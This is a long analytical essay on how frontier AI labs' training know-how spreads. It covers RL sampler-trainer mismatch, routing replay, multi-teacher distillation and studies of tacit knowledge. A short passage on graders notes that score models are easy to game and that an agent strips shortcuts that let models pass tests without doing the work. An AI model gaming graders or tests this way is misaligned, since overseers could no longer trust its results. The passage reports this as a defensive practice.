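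Long outputs can also leave chips idle. An agent that repairs software writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, and Nvidia allows up to two hours for each attempt in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). If the trainer waits for a whole batch, one slow attempt holds up most of the chips. Labs therefore let the sampler keep writing while the trainer works on finished attempts. Those attempts can be stale, because the model may have changed several times since the sampler began them. Nvidia accepts attempts that are at most one update old. Zhipu, in *GLM-5* (2026), also discards old attempts but describes the limit only as "a predefined threshold", so a reader has to find a suitable value by experiment.

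Agent tasks also need environments, which are sealed-off computers where the model can run commands and a program can test the result. Zhipu's engineers built more than 10,000 for software repair alone, in nine programming languages. These environments sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the model. Counting a crash as a failure would discourage whatever the model was doing at the time, so Zhipu's engineers record why each attempt failed and leave out the crashes. But GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, and now some are missing. If more than half of the group's attempts are valid, the software fills the gaps by repeating valid ones. Otherwise it drops the group. This rule is simple, but nothing in the R1-Zero recipe indicates that a lab will need it.

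Graders also become harder to trust. A program can check a mathematical answer but not whether a reply is tactful or well written. To judge these qualities, Zhipu combines fixed rules with two kinds of model. Its researchers found that models trained to output a score are more consistent than language models that assess a reply, but easier to game. For command-line tasks, an AI agent revises each exercise to remove shortcuts that would let a model pass the tests without doing the work.

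### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A correct recipe can fail, for example, because the sampler and the trainer round numbers differently. Even with the same parameters, they may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they use different routines, add numbers in different orders and often store them in different formats. The recipe assumes that the model being trained generated the attempts, but in practice they come from a slightly different model.

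Engineers measure the gap between the trainer and the sampler in log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that each gives to a token. Suppose the gap is 0.0005 per token, so the two probabilities differ by 0.05%, and an attempt is 10,000 tokens long. If the trainer's figure is always higher, the gaps add up to 5, and the trainer gives the whole attempt *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times the probability that the sampler did. If the signs are random, the gaps mostly cancel, and their total is typically 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a ratio of only about 1.05. The average size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Over 100 tokens, even errors that all have the same sign give a ratio of only 1.05, which may be one reason why cheap replications with short answers ran so smoothly.

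Real gaps are also very uneven. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports an experiment in which the average gap was small but some tokens had gaps of nearly 1.0, about as much as 2,000 tokens with gaps of 0.0005 combined. In another example, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line.

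Rounding errors do more harm in mixture-of-experts models because the router either uses an expert or skips it. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can swap one for the other. If the sampler uses experts 2 and 7 for a token and the trainer uses 2 and 8, the update changes expert 8, which wasn't used to generate the token, and expert 7 isn't updated.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to different experts in training than in inference. They had a 30-billion-parameter model answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same roughly 20 million tokens through the trainer. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability differed by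 more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

The 2026 diagnostic study tested whether such disagreements can ruin training by themselves. It compared two training runs of the same 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in the sampler. One used a standard sampler, and the other used a sampler built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. With the standard sampler, the model improved for about 280 steps and then got worse, and its average reward on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact sampler, it reached 0.534.

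The fault can also wreck the training of small models. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that was not a mixture of experts, the exact sampler kept the training reward at about 0.93. Without it, the result depended on how the trainer got the probabilities GRPO uses, which are those of each attempt under the older copy of the model that wrote it. When the trainer recalculated them, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. When it used the sampler's own figures, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. In a related check, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the opposite direction from the one the reward favored.

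Engineers normally watch an estimate of how far each update moves the model. In the run where the trainer recalculated the probabilities, this estimate stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward more than halved. A team that had not seen this fault before could easily have blamed the reward, the data or the recipe itself.

### The published fixes

One correction is to multiply each token's influence on the update by the ratio of the trainer's probability for that token to the sampler's. Truncated importance sampling caps this ratio, typically at 2. A related method, IcePop, excludes any token whose ratio falls outside a set range. Ma and colleagues cited both methods in October 2025, and four months later Zhipu reported using IcePop for GLM-5, with a range of 0.5 to 2.

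Both methods limit the harm from extreme tokens, but neither would do much about the steady gap of 0.0005. Each token would have a ratio of 1.0005, well inside the range, even though the ratio for the whole attempt is 148. The general reason, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the per-token ratio corrects the probability of the next token but not that of the text before it.

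Ma and colleagues proposed replaying the routing choices. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer must use the same ones. The trainer still calculates how much weight each expert gets, so the router can keep learning. They tested this on two versions of the 30-billion-parameter model, in runs of up to 180 steps. The table gives the best average score on four sets of mathematics problems and the step at which training collapsed, if it did.

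| Method | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 62.2 (collapsed at step 60) | 61.7 (collapsed at step 105) |
| With truncated importance sampling | 66.2 (collapsed at step 105) | 69.2 |
| With replayed routing | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| With both | 70.1 | 69.2 |

Replay also helped on software repair. The model trained with replay solved 38.6% of the test problems, compared with 31.8% for a run without it, which collapsed after about 90 steps. Replay slowed training by only 3.45%. These runs show that replay prevents an early collapse, but R1-Zero was more than 20 times as large and trained for 10,400 steps, so they don't show that replay is enough for a full-sized run.

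Others took up replay within months. In February 2026, Zhipu's researchers mentioned it as the way to keep routing consistent in mixture-of-experts models. In May, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) described it as the most important change specific to such models for stable reinforcement learning. By September, users of Miles could switch it on with a single command-line option. That month, however, *T1* (2026), which describes a command-line agent, reported that the public software supplied only the basic parts. Its engineers had to write the code that captures the routing choices, keeps them aligned over many turns and handles missing or faulty records.

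Replay is not practical for every design. GLM-5 uses a form of attention in which each token looks back at only 2,048 selected earlier tokens, and rounding errors can change that selection too. Miles needs about 60 megabytes to record eight experts per token for an attempt of 32,000 tokens. Recording 2,048 selections per token would take 256 times as much, or about 15 gigabytes per attempt. Zhipu's engineers therefore used a slightly slower selection routine that always gives the same result for the same input. Faster routines whose results could vary had made performance drop drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning.

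A more thorough remedy is to remove the rounding differences. In September 2025 the start-up Thinking Machines Lab published routines whose results do not depend on how many requests a chip is handling at once. The exact sampler in the diagnostic study builds on this work. A year later, Miles could make the two systems agree perfectly, but only for two small models without experts, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and sampling was slower.

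Labs can also reduce the gap by matching number formats. Ma and colleagues mention that MiniMax raised its output layer to 32 bits and that another team used FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. When Miles runs the trainer and sampler in a low-precision format, it enforces the same rules when it converts the starting model, inside the trainer, inside the sampler and when it sends new parameters. An exception for one part of the model has to be made in all four places.

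Not every model needs this care. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report that a 4-bit sampler matched a 16-bit trainer about as closely as a 16-bit sampler did. They suspect this is because only 47% of the parameters K3 uses for a token are in low precision, compared with about 97% for GLM-5.2.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes the mismatch to how training proceeds rather than to rounding. It proposes making updates smaller when the average answer suddenly gets longer, which worked better in its tests than corrected weights. The diagnostic study shows that rounding alone can start a collapse, but the two findings are compatible. Ma and colleagues saw the mismatch grow during training until, in one run, 10% of the tokens differed by more than a factor of two. Smaller updates could slow that growth without removing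 its cause.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that a correction that works for rounding errors can fail when the sampler is using old parameters. Their own method handled old parameters well, but they tested it only on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. RadixArk left replay off when it trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, and notes that replay may help little when the sampler and trainer run at the same time, because many other things then differ. A year after Ma and colleagues published replay, *Router Drift Control* (2026) was still proposing new ways to manage routing differences. Each fix is short enough to count as a recipe, but choosing the right one for a given run still takes know-how.

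### How alike the labs' methods are

If labs differed mainly in their know-how about staged training, their pipelines might look very different from one another. The accounts published in 2026 show some variety and a clear trend.

| Model | Training after pretraining | How the lab combines the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January) | Supervised examples in text only, then reinforcement learning on text and images together | No separate step described |
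| GLM-5 (February) | Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general behaviour | Distillation from the earlier stages |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June) | Separate reinforcement learning for three specialists | Supervised training on the specialists' outputs, then more reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning for nine specialists | Distillation from all nine into one model |

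The descriptions of K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 come from Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between two researchers who worked on Olmo 3. The description of K3 comes from *Kimi K3*, notes by Diogenes and Oratis on Moonshot's technical report. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) itself presents joint training on text and images as a strength, because each improves the other.

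Stages are necessary because a model can lose one skill while it learns another. Zhipu's researchers mixed mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in one stage and saw steady gains in all four. But they found that training for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour in sequence can erode what the model learned earlier. Similarly, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports training reasoning and agent skills in separate models because the two kinds of task are so different that optimising for both at once can create conflicts.

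Labs increasingly use on-policy distillation to recombine the skills. The student, which is the model being trained, writes an answer, and a specialist model called the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25, the advantage is the logarithm of 0.25 / 0.5, or −0.69, and training makes the token less likely. Each token gets its own score, whereas outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole attempt. GLM-5's engineers therefore no longer needed a group of attempts to compare and generated only one per question.

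According to Interconnects, the Chinese company Xiaomi was the first to use several teachers in this way, for its MiMo Flash V2 model in January 2026. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4 in April, and Nvidia did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. By November, *IQuest-Q1* (2026) had described the same method with four teachers and the *Beam Model Technical Report* with two. Moonshot moved from a single joint run for K2.5 to nine teachers for K3 in about six months. So many labs adopted the technique so quickly that it can hardly give any of them a lasting lead. They still divide the work in very different ways, though, and the published accounts support these choices more with arguments than with measurements.

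Running such a pipeline takes more than knowing its stages. One reason for its popularity, according to Interconnects, is that separate teams can train specialists at the same time, but this also makes it hard for a small institution to run. Nathan Lambert, who hosts Interconnects, recalled that turning Olmo 3 into a reasoning model was close to the limit of what the Allen Institute for AI could organise, and that this is partly why its recipe is simple. Olmo 3 came out about ten months after R1, which Finbarr Timbers thought was not bad, although six months would have been better.

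### Evidence for each side

The best evidence that recipes suffice comes from outsiders who trained models they had not built. Moonshot promised to release K3's parameters by 27 July 2026. By 28 August, Feng and Bertoncini's company, Applied Compute, was offering customers full reinforcement learning on this 2.8-trillion-parameter model. In a trial run on a long coding task, K3 took 50 steps and less than a day to match what a model of roughly 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. Moonshot had also released much of its engineering code, including the system that runs the sealed-off computers for agent training, and by 9 September RadixArk's engineers were using that system with Miles. Less well-known labs have also managed large runs. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model,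 which was released along with the training software.

Yet the K3 team also had to find out a lot for itself. To save time, the sampling software multiplies two sets of K3's parameters when it loads the model and keeps the product. When new parameters arrived during training, the software went on using the old product. The answers got worse without any error message until the engineers found the fault and made the software recalculate the product after every update. In another part of the program, a standard implementation of a simple mathematical function would have used more than 100 of each chip's roughly 270 gigabytes of memory. The engineers rewrote it and saved about 90 gigabytes. A description of the training recipe would not have covered either problem, but other teams can now read about both in the engineers' article.

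These faults come from a model's design as much as from its size. The stale product arises from a new way of connecting K3's layers, GLM-5's unstable selection from its form of attention, and the swapped experts from routing. In an earlier article, Interconnects reported that results from small post-training experiments transfer extremely well to larger models, and that switching base models is harder than scaling up. If that holds for mixture-of-experts models, labs that build on the same public designs can share most of their fixes. A lab with a secret architecture would have to find its own faults, but its fixes would be less useful to a rival that stole them.

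Public explanations of training problems may come late. DeepSeek finished training R1-Zero, a very large mixture-of-experts model, at least nine months before Ma and colleagues explained why such runs collapse. Either DeepSeek's settings happened to avoid the problem or its engineers had already dealt with it. If o1, announced earlier still, is also a mixture-of-experts model, the same must be true of OpenAI. Public fixes can therefore spread within months while the leading labs are already working on problems that outsiders have not met.

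On balance, the recipe alone is not enough at large scale, because runs that follow it correctly can still collapse. A capable team with the recipe, public software and an open base model can get a large run working within months, but that does not show that the team can match the best closed labs.

A controlled trial could show whether experience still matters once the software is public. A team that has never trained a model as large as DeepSeek's V3-Base could run the R1-Zero recipe on it, using the published settings and public tools, and record every failed attempt. If the team came close to R1-Zero's 77.9% on the 2024 AIME on the first or second try, the know-how that DeepSeek needed in early 2025 would now be part of the software. If the team needed ten tries, or never got there, the recipe would still depend on experience that the papers leave out. Such a trial would be cheap at the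 $202,000 that DeepSeek reported for its own run.

That would settle the question only for the scale of early 2025. To learn about the frontier, researchers would have to repeat the trial with ten and then a hundred times the compute, and give an experienced team the same base model, chips and software for comparison. If the newcomers stayed a few weeks behind at every scale, recipes and public tools would be enough. If the delay grew from weeks to many months as the runs got larger, the leaders would have an advantage from know-how that increased with each new generation of models.

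## How fast does know-how move between labs?

If large training runs need know-how that no recipe contains, a leader keeps its advantage only until rivals get that know-how too. Rivals can hire people who have it, read other labs' publications, rediscover it through their own failed runs, or do without it by training on the leader's outputs. People who think key advances spread fast expect at least one of these routes to be quick. People who think engineering protects a lead expect the most valuable know-how to move only with experienced staff, and slowly even then. Sociologists and management researchers studied how practical knowledge spreads long before language models existed, and some measured the delays.

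### What the laser builders could not learn from papers

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) describes a cyclist who keeps his balance without being able to say how, and who may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi accepts that filming the cyclist and identifying some of his movements helps in training. But a learner who has practised each movement separately still has to discover by his own effort how to combine them, which the teacher could not tell him. Medicine is a closer parallel to an engineer watching a loss curve. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but Polanyi considers this knowledge useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

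*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied how much time learners lose when instructions fall short. It followed one device, the TEA laser, from laboratory to laboratory. This is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which experts had told its inventors was impossible. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

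In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others, then checked his list against grant applications, the published literature and a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country. These checks turned up no others. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

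Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded learned through visits and telephone calls, or from someone who had worked in a laboratory that already had one. Four of the 12 transfers of information he traced involved a person moving for a long period. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser of its own. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

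Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. Complete openness would not have solved the problem, though, because the builders did not know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

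For AI labs, the study's dates matter more than the point it is usually cited for, that written accounts are not enough to pass on know-how. Eighteen months after the announcement, seven laboratories in one country had the laser or were working on it. One British laboratory and one French one had built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. Tacit knowledge made copying harder and more expensive, but the two years of military secrecy probably protected the Canadian lead for longer.

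Some knowledge moves slowly. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a set of Russian measurements on sapphire, at least partly because the technique was hard to pass on. AI engineers have an advantage over physicists because much of their apparatus is software. A team that downloads a working program also gets the small details that make it work, whether or not anyone knows they matter.

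### Knowledge that sticks inside one company

Information that is hard to move is usually called "sticky," a term from the economist Eric von Hippel. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines stickiness as the extra cost of moving a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Tacit knowledge is therefore only one kind of sticky information, as von Hippel notes in his *Collected Papers*. Information can also be sticky because there is a lot of it, because its owner charges for it, or because the person who wants it lacks the background to use it.

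Know-how is sometimes hard to transfer because nobody knows it is worth mentioning. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who worried about copying a gravity wave detector, since the original might work only because a technician always weighed down the glued parts with a copy of a physics journal. That habit could be described in one line. Likewise, nobody knew that Nvidia's switch from 32-bit to 16-bit sums was worth mentioning until it spoiled a training run.

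Von Hippel also reports a study by the economist David Teece of 26 projects in which companies moved a technology from one country to another. Both sides cooperated fully, but the cost of transferring know-how, excluding equipment and blueprints, still averaged 19% of the project's budget and ranged from 2% to 59%. An AI lab that wants a rival's know-how does not get this cooperation.

Owners of information have a reason to make it easier to transfer if they expect to pass it on often. This would explain why Nvidia packages know-how about its chips for all its customers, while nobody packages know-how about the faults of one lab's cluster, which only that lab uses.

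Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, asked why good practices fail to spread even between units of the same firm, where competition and patents are not obstacles. Eight companies, including Chevron, British Petroleum and Rank Xerox, gave him examples of practices they had tried to copy between units. He chose only practices that needed many people to work together, such as procedures for developing software. He surveyed the unit that had each practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party who had watched the transfer, and got 271 replies about 122 transfers.

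The questionnaires measured nine possible obstacles and several signs of difficulty, such as delays and unexpected problems. Szulanski used canonical correlation, which weights the obstacles and the signs of difficulty so that their two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. Obstacles with larger weights contribute more to that correlation.

| Obstacle | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks the background to use the knowledge | 0.53 |
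| Nobody fully understands why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |

What the recipient already knew mattered far more than the jealousy and resistance to change that managers usually blamed. Only 87 replies were complete enough for the main calculation, but the three largest obstacles stayed the same when Szulanski repeated it with 142. The companies also mostly left out transfers they had abandoned, and a correlation does not prove that an obstacle caused a difficulty.

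If AI labs resemble these firms, the same know-how can reach one rival quickly and another slowly. An engineer at Google who reads DeepSeek's account of expert routing has probably dealt with the imbalance it describes and can use the fix the same week. A newcomer with money and the same paper may not recognise the problem when it appears. Brundage's claim that rivals catch up within months would then hold for labs that already train large models, while Schulman's "something of a moat" would apply to new entrants.

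### Hiring the people who know

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) lists as relational, somatic and collective. Relational knowledge comes from a person's own practice and dealings with others, and a colleague can pick up much of it. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, which matters little in training language models. Collective knowledge belongs to a group. A rival can get a lab's know-how by hiring a few people if it is mostly relational, but needs a team if it is mostly collective.

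A group of OpenAI staff who left together founded Anthropic in 2021. By one account, they drew on their experience to build the infrastructure for training large models from scratch in less than a year. This is good evidence that a team can take know-how with it when it leaves a lab. There is also evidence from the same period that experience was not essential. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers with very little money, trained a model of about 20 billion parameters using a simple design change that Google also adopted for PaLM. But PaLM had more than 500 billion parameters, over 25 times as many, and the volunteers never had to keep a training run of that size going.

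Elon Musk's company xAI is a later example. Musk announced it in July 2023 with about a dozen founding staff, many from OpenAI and Google. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which competed with the leading models of the time. So experienced recruits and an enormous cluster took a new company close to the frontier in 19 months. The recruits could run a huge training job, but Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 3 used about 13 times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests they did not bring many of the small efficiency gains that older labs had collected. xAI apparently made up for this by using more chips.

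Meta is the most informative case because it already had the chips and some of the best cluster engineers in the industry. Its Llama models still got a "middling reaction", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). After Llama 4 came out in April 2025, some people accused the company of training on test questions. A Meta executive who has since left flatly denied it (Fortune, 2026). Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work, and rebuilt the team from scratch.

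In April 2026 Meta's new group released Muse Spark. The group had spent nine months rebuilding its model design, training methods and data selection, and Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). In October, about 15 months after founding the group in mid-2025, Meta launched another family of models that it says can compete at the frontier, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. Forlini (2026) accepts the claim in the headline *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*.

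Part of the tenfold saving would have come anyway, because methods improve everywhere and Maverick and Muse Spark are a year apart. At Amodei's rate, by which the cost of a given performance falls fourfold a year, ordinary progress explains a factor of 4 and leaves a factor of 2.5. At the slower rate that the RAND researchers cite, a halving every eight months, it explains a factor of 2.8 and leaves about 3.5. At those same rates, the remainder equals between 8 and 15 months of progress. That is roughly how far Meta had fallen behind in efficiency, and Meta caught up in nine months of work.

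The calculation is fragile. Meta compared its new model with Maverick, its own disappointing earlier model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* also describes the new model as a reasoning model, which Maverick was not. If the comparison included gains from reasoning, a public recipe would explain much of the saving. Outsiders also can't separate what the new staff knew when they arrived from what they read or discovered afterwards. Still, the case shows that neither chips nor cluster engineering was enough in 2025, and that a company able to pay almost any price could fix whatever was missing in little more than a year.

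Staff moves cannot fully explain how know-how spreads, since some labs caught up with hardly any. DeepSeek's Liang said that nobody on the team behind V2 had returned from abroad. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so few people carry know-how from American labs to Chinese ones. Yet DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months in 2026, so its engineers must have learned most of what they needed in other ways.

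The law does little to slow staff moves. A company can sue a former employee who takes code or documents, as in the case of the Google engineer who copied source files. But trade-secret law does not cover the general skill and experience people gain in a job, and a company that sues has to identify the secret it lost, which is difficult if nobody wrote it down. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also does not enforce most noncompete agreements. An engineer who has learned to tell when a run is about to fail can therefore legally use that skill at a rival.

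### Five to ten people

In the recorded conversation about GPT-4.5 in April 2025, OpenAI's staff estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, which had originally taken hundreds. OpenAI had finished the model about two and a half years earlier.

The estimate could mean that know-how had leaked, but everyone also had access to better chips, free software that handled more of the work, and published papers on how to train mixture-of-experts models, which OpenAI's engineers had once had to work out alone. Cost would not have stopped an outside team either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about six times as much compute as V3, so at the price per operation that DeepSeek reported, that compute would cost about $35 million.

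The estimate could equally mean that know-how had stayed inside OpenAI, where the five to ten people worked. They would start with its code, cleaned data, private tests and records of what went wrong the first time, and could ask colleagues why a setting had its value. Ten equally talented outsiders would have none of this. The estimate indicates how much a lab saves by having done something before, but not how much of that saving its rivals share.

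Interconnects estimates that a few engineers could apply the public Tülu 3 recipe, which suggests that outsiders also save a great deal when the first lab documents its method. When the first lab doesn't publish its method, as with GPT-4, outsiders get the saving only after another lab rediscovers and describes it. DeepSeek did that for GPT-4-class models with V3 at the end of 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. By then outside teams had no reason to train such a model themselves, because they could download V3.

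The estimate also suggests that a lab's know-how becomes easier to lose as the lab simplifies its methods. If a handful of people can repeat a project that once took hundreds, a rival needs to recruit only a handful. They would arrive without the code, but each would know several parts of the system, whereas someone who left the project when it employed hundreds might have known only one. A few recruits would be less useful for repeating a large new project, because hardly anyone has seen all of it. Know-how about the newest model is therefore probably safest during the training run and for some months afterwards.

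### Training logs and playbooks

Towards the end of his study, Collins came across an unusual article about the TEA laser that included scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory decided to build from it, and first telephoned its authors to check that the tolerances were right. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

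Some AI developers now publish practical details of how they train their models. In October 2025 Hugging Face released a long playbook on how its staff trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, including the options they tested and the faults they had to track down. Stanford's Marin project posts its experiments while they are running, including the failures. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so readers can rerun a stage of training and compare the result, which no reader of a laser article could do.

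Small teams, such as those behind OPEN-1B and Dory, have achieved a lot with published data and methods. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with about a sixth as many tokens, although its pipeline included distillation, so the result depended partly on other labs' models.

These models are all much smaller than frontier models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. No frontier lab has published a complete log of its largest run. DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft describe selected incidents, usually ones they solved. These gaps matter because failures differ with scale. A playbook from a job on a few hundred chips can teach a team to save checkpoints, test one change at a time and distrust sudden improvements, but it can't show what happens when 100,000 chips reconnect after a crash.

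Even a complete log has the gap that Polanyi described. It records that the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model, but not the other explanations for the problem that they considered and dismissed first. Experienced readers can often guess these, so published logs probably help them most, although they need the help least. Inexperienced readers cannot, and this lack of experience is the largest obstacle Szulanski found.

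Publication is still the fastest way for any single piece of know-how to move between labs. Routing replay, for example, became an option in free software within a year of the paper that proposed it. The delay that matters comes earlier, between a leading lab's first use of a method and someone's decision to publish it. Outsiders can rarely measure this delay, because labs that keep a method secret don't reveal when they found it.

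### Copying the model instead of the know-how

Distillation lets a follower skip much of this, because it needs only the leader's answers, not its methods. Schulman thought it helped smaller companies catch up, but he told Patel that the biggest ones probably held back because it broke the terms of service and would hurt their pride. He suspected that some copying also happened by accident. Companies pay people to write or rate training examples, and some of these people paste the task into their favourite chatbot and hand in its answer, which puts a competitor's style into the training data.

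In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, compared with the roughly 4 billion needed to distill R1. Nathan Lambert thought 100 billion was enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost only $1.5 million. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its accusation does not establish how much training on Claude's outputs improved any of their models.

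DeepSeek's own experiments, in which it trained several open Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, give a better idea of what distillation can transfer. The table uses scores compiled by Epoch AI. The parameter count for R1 includes only the parameters used for any one token.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME, contest mathematics (%) | MATH, easier mathematics (%) | GPQA, graduate science (%) |
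|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, largest | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest distilled model scores within about 7 points of R1 on the AIME, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size reached only 47.0% with reinforcement learning alone. At this size, imitating a strong model worked much better than following the recipe that had produced it. The smaller models fall slightly behind on easy mathematics but far behind on hard mathematics and science.

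Epoch AI estimates, on admittedly thin evidence, that a follower can save severalfold on compute through distillation. On GPQA, distilled models seem to need several times less pretraining compute than ordinary ones. On MATH the saving appears to be a hundredfold or more, and Epoch AI treats the large gap between the two tests as a reason to distrust both. It also looks at OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, seem to have several times fewer parameters than the full-size models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual recall, and a reduction in parameters doesn't translate directly into a reduction in training compute.

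Several things limit what followers can gain from distillation. A student much smaller than its teacher cannot hold all of the teacher's knowledge, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on real work. A lab will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning, and the environments and software it requires, to make its model reason well across many kinds of task. The leader can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers, so that followers have nothing to copy.

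Distillation also makes it harder to tell how fast know-how moves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against dropping safety rules for the sake of a lead, on the grounds that advantages "evaporate in months". It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But distillation can close the gap in scores between released models while the follower's engineers are still a year behind in their ability to build the next one. If American labs stopped releasing their best models, the scores would still look close, but followers would lose access to the distillation that had helped them keep up.

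### Weeks, months or years

The times in this table are estimates from the cases above, and none comes from a controlled comparison.

| What moves | How it reaches a rival | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| A single fix that somebody has published | Papers and free software | Weeks for an experienced lab, months for others |
| The behaviour of a model on sale | Distillation | Weeks to collect the answers, then one training run |
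| The ability to run very large jobs | Hiring an experienced team | Nine months to two years, with enough chips |
| A method its inventor keeps secret | Rediscovery, leaks | Months to about two years |
| The faults of one particular cluster | It hardly moves | Obsolete when the hardware changes |

Know-how alone did not keep a capable, well-funded rival away for much longer than two years in any of the AI cases, and the delay between labs that already train large models is usually a few months. No known AI case matches the twenty years that the sapphire measurements took, and far more people and money are pursuing the same results in AI. This favours the view that know-how leaks, if a decisive lead would have to last for years. But if a nine-month lead could be decisive, know-how spreads slowly enough to provide one, especially against a rival that has to build its team first.

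The cases probably make catching up look easier than it is, because successful followers announce their models while failed attempts go unreported. Szulanski's research had the same problem with abandoned transfers. Some companies must have hired well, read the published research and bought chips without getting near the frontier. Knowing why they failed would show which know-how does not move between labs.

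Researchers could use public records to study staff moves directly. Technical reports list contributors, and DeepSeek also marked those who had left. A study could trace these people to their next employers and check whether each lab's models improved faster than its compute would predict in the year after it hired them. Faster improvement wouldn't prove that the hires caused it, since good engineers tend to join labs that are already improving. Nobody appears to have made even this simple comparison, so claims about how much know-how leaves with staff still rest on a handful of companies and on what their founders choose to say.

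## Will AI that does engineering make know-how easy to copy?

A lab that lacked know-how once had to hire people who had it or learn from its own failed runs. In 2026 it could also get some by paying for AI agents that do engineering, which several companies sell. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep working for hours.

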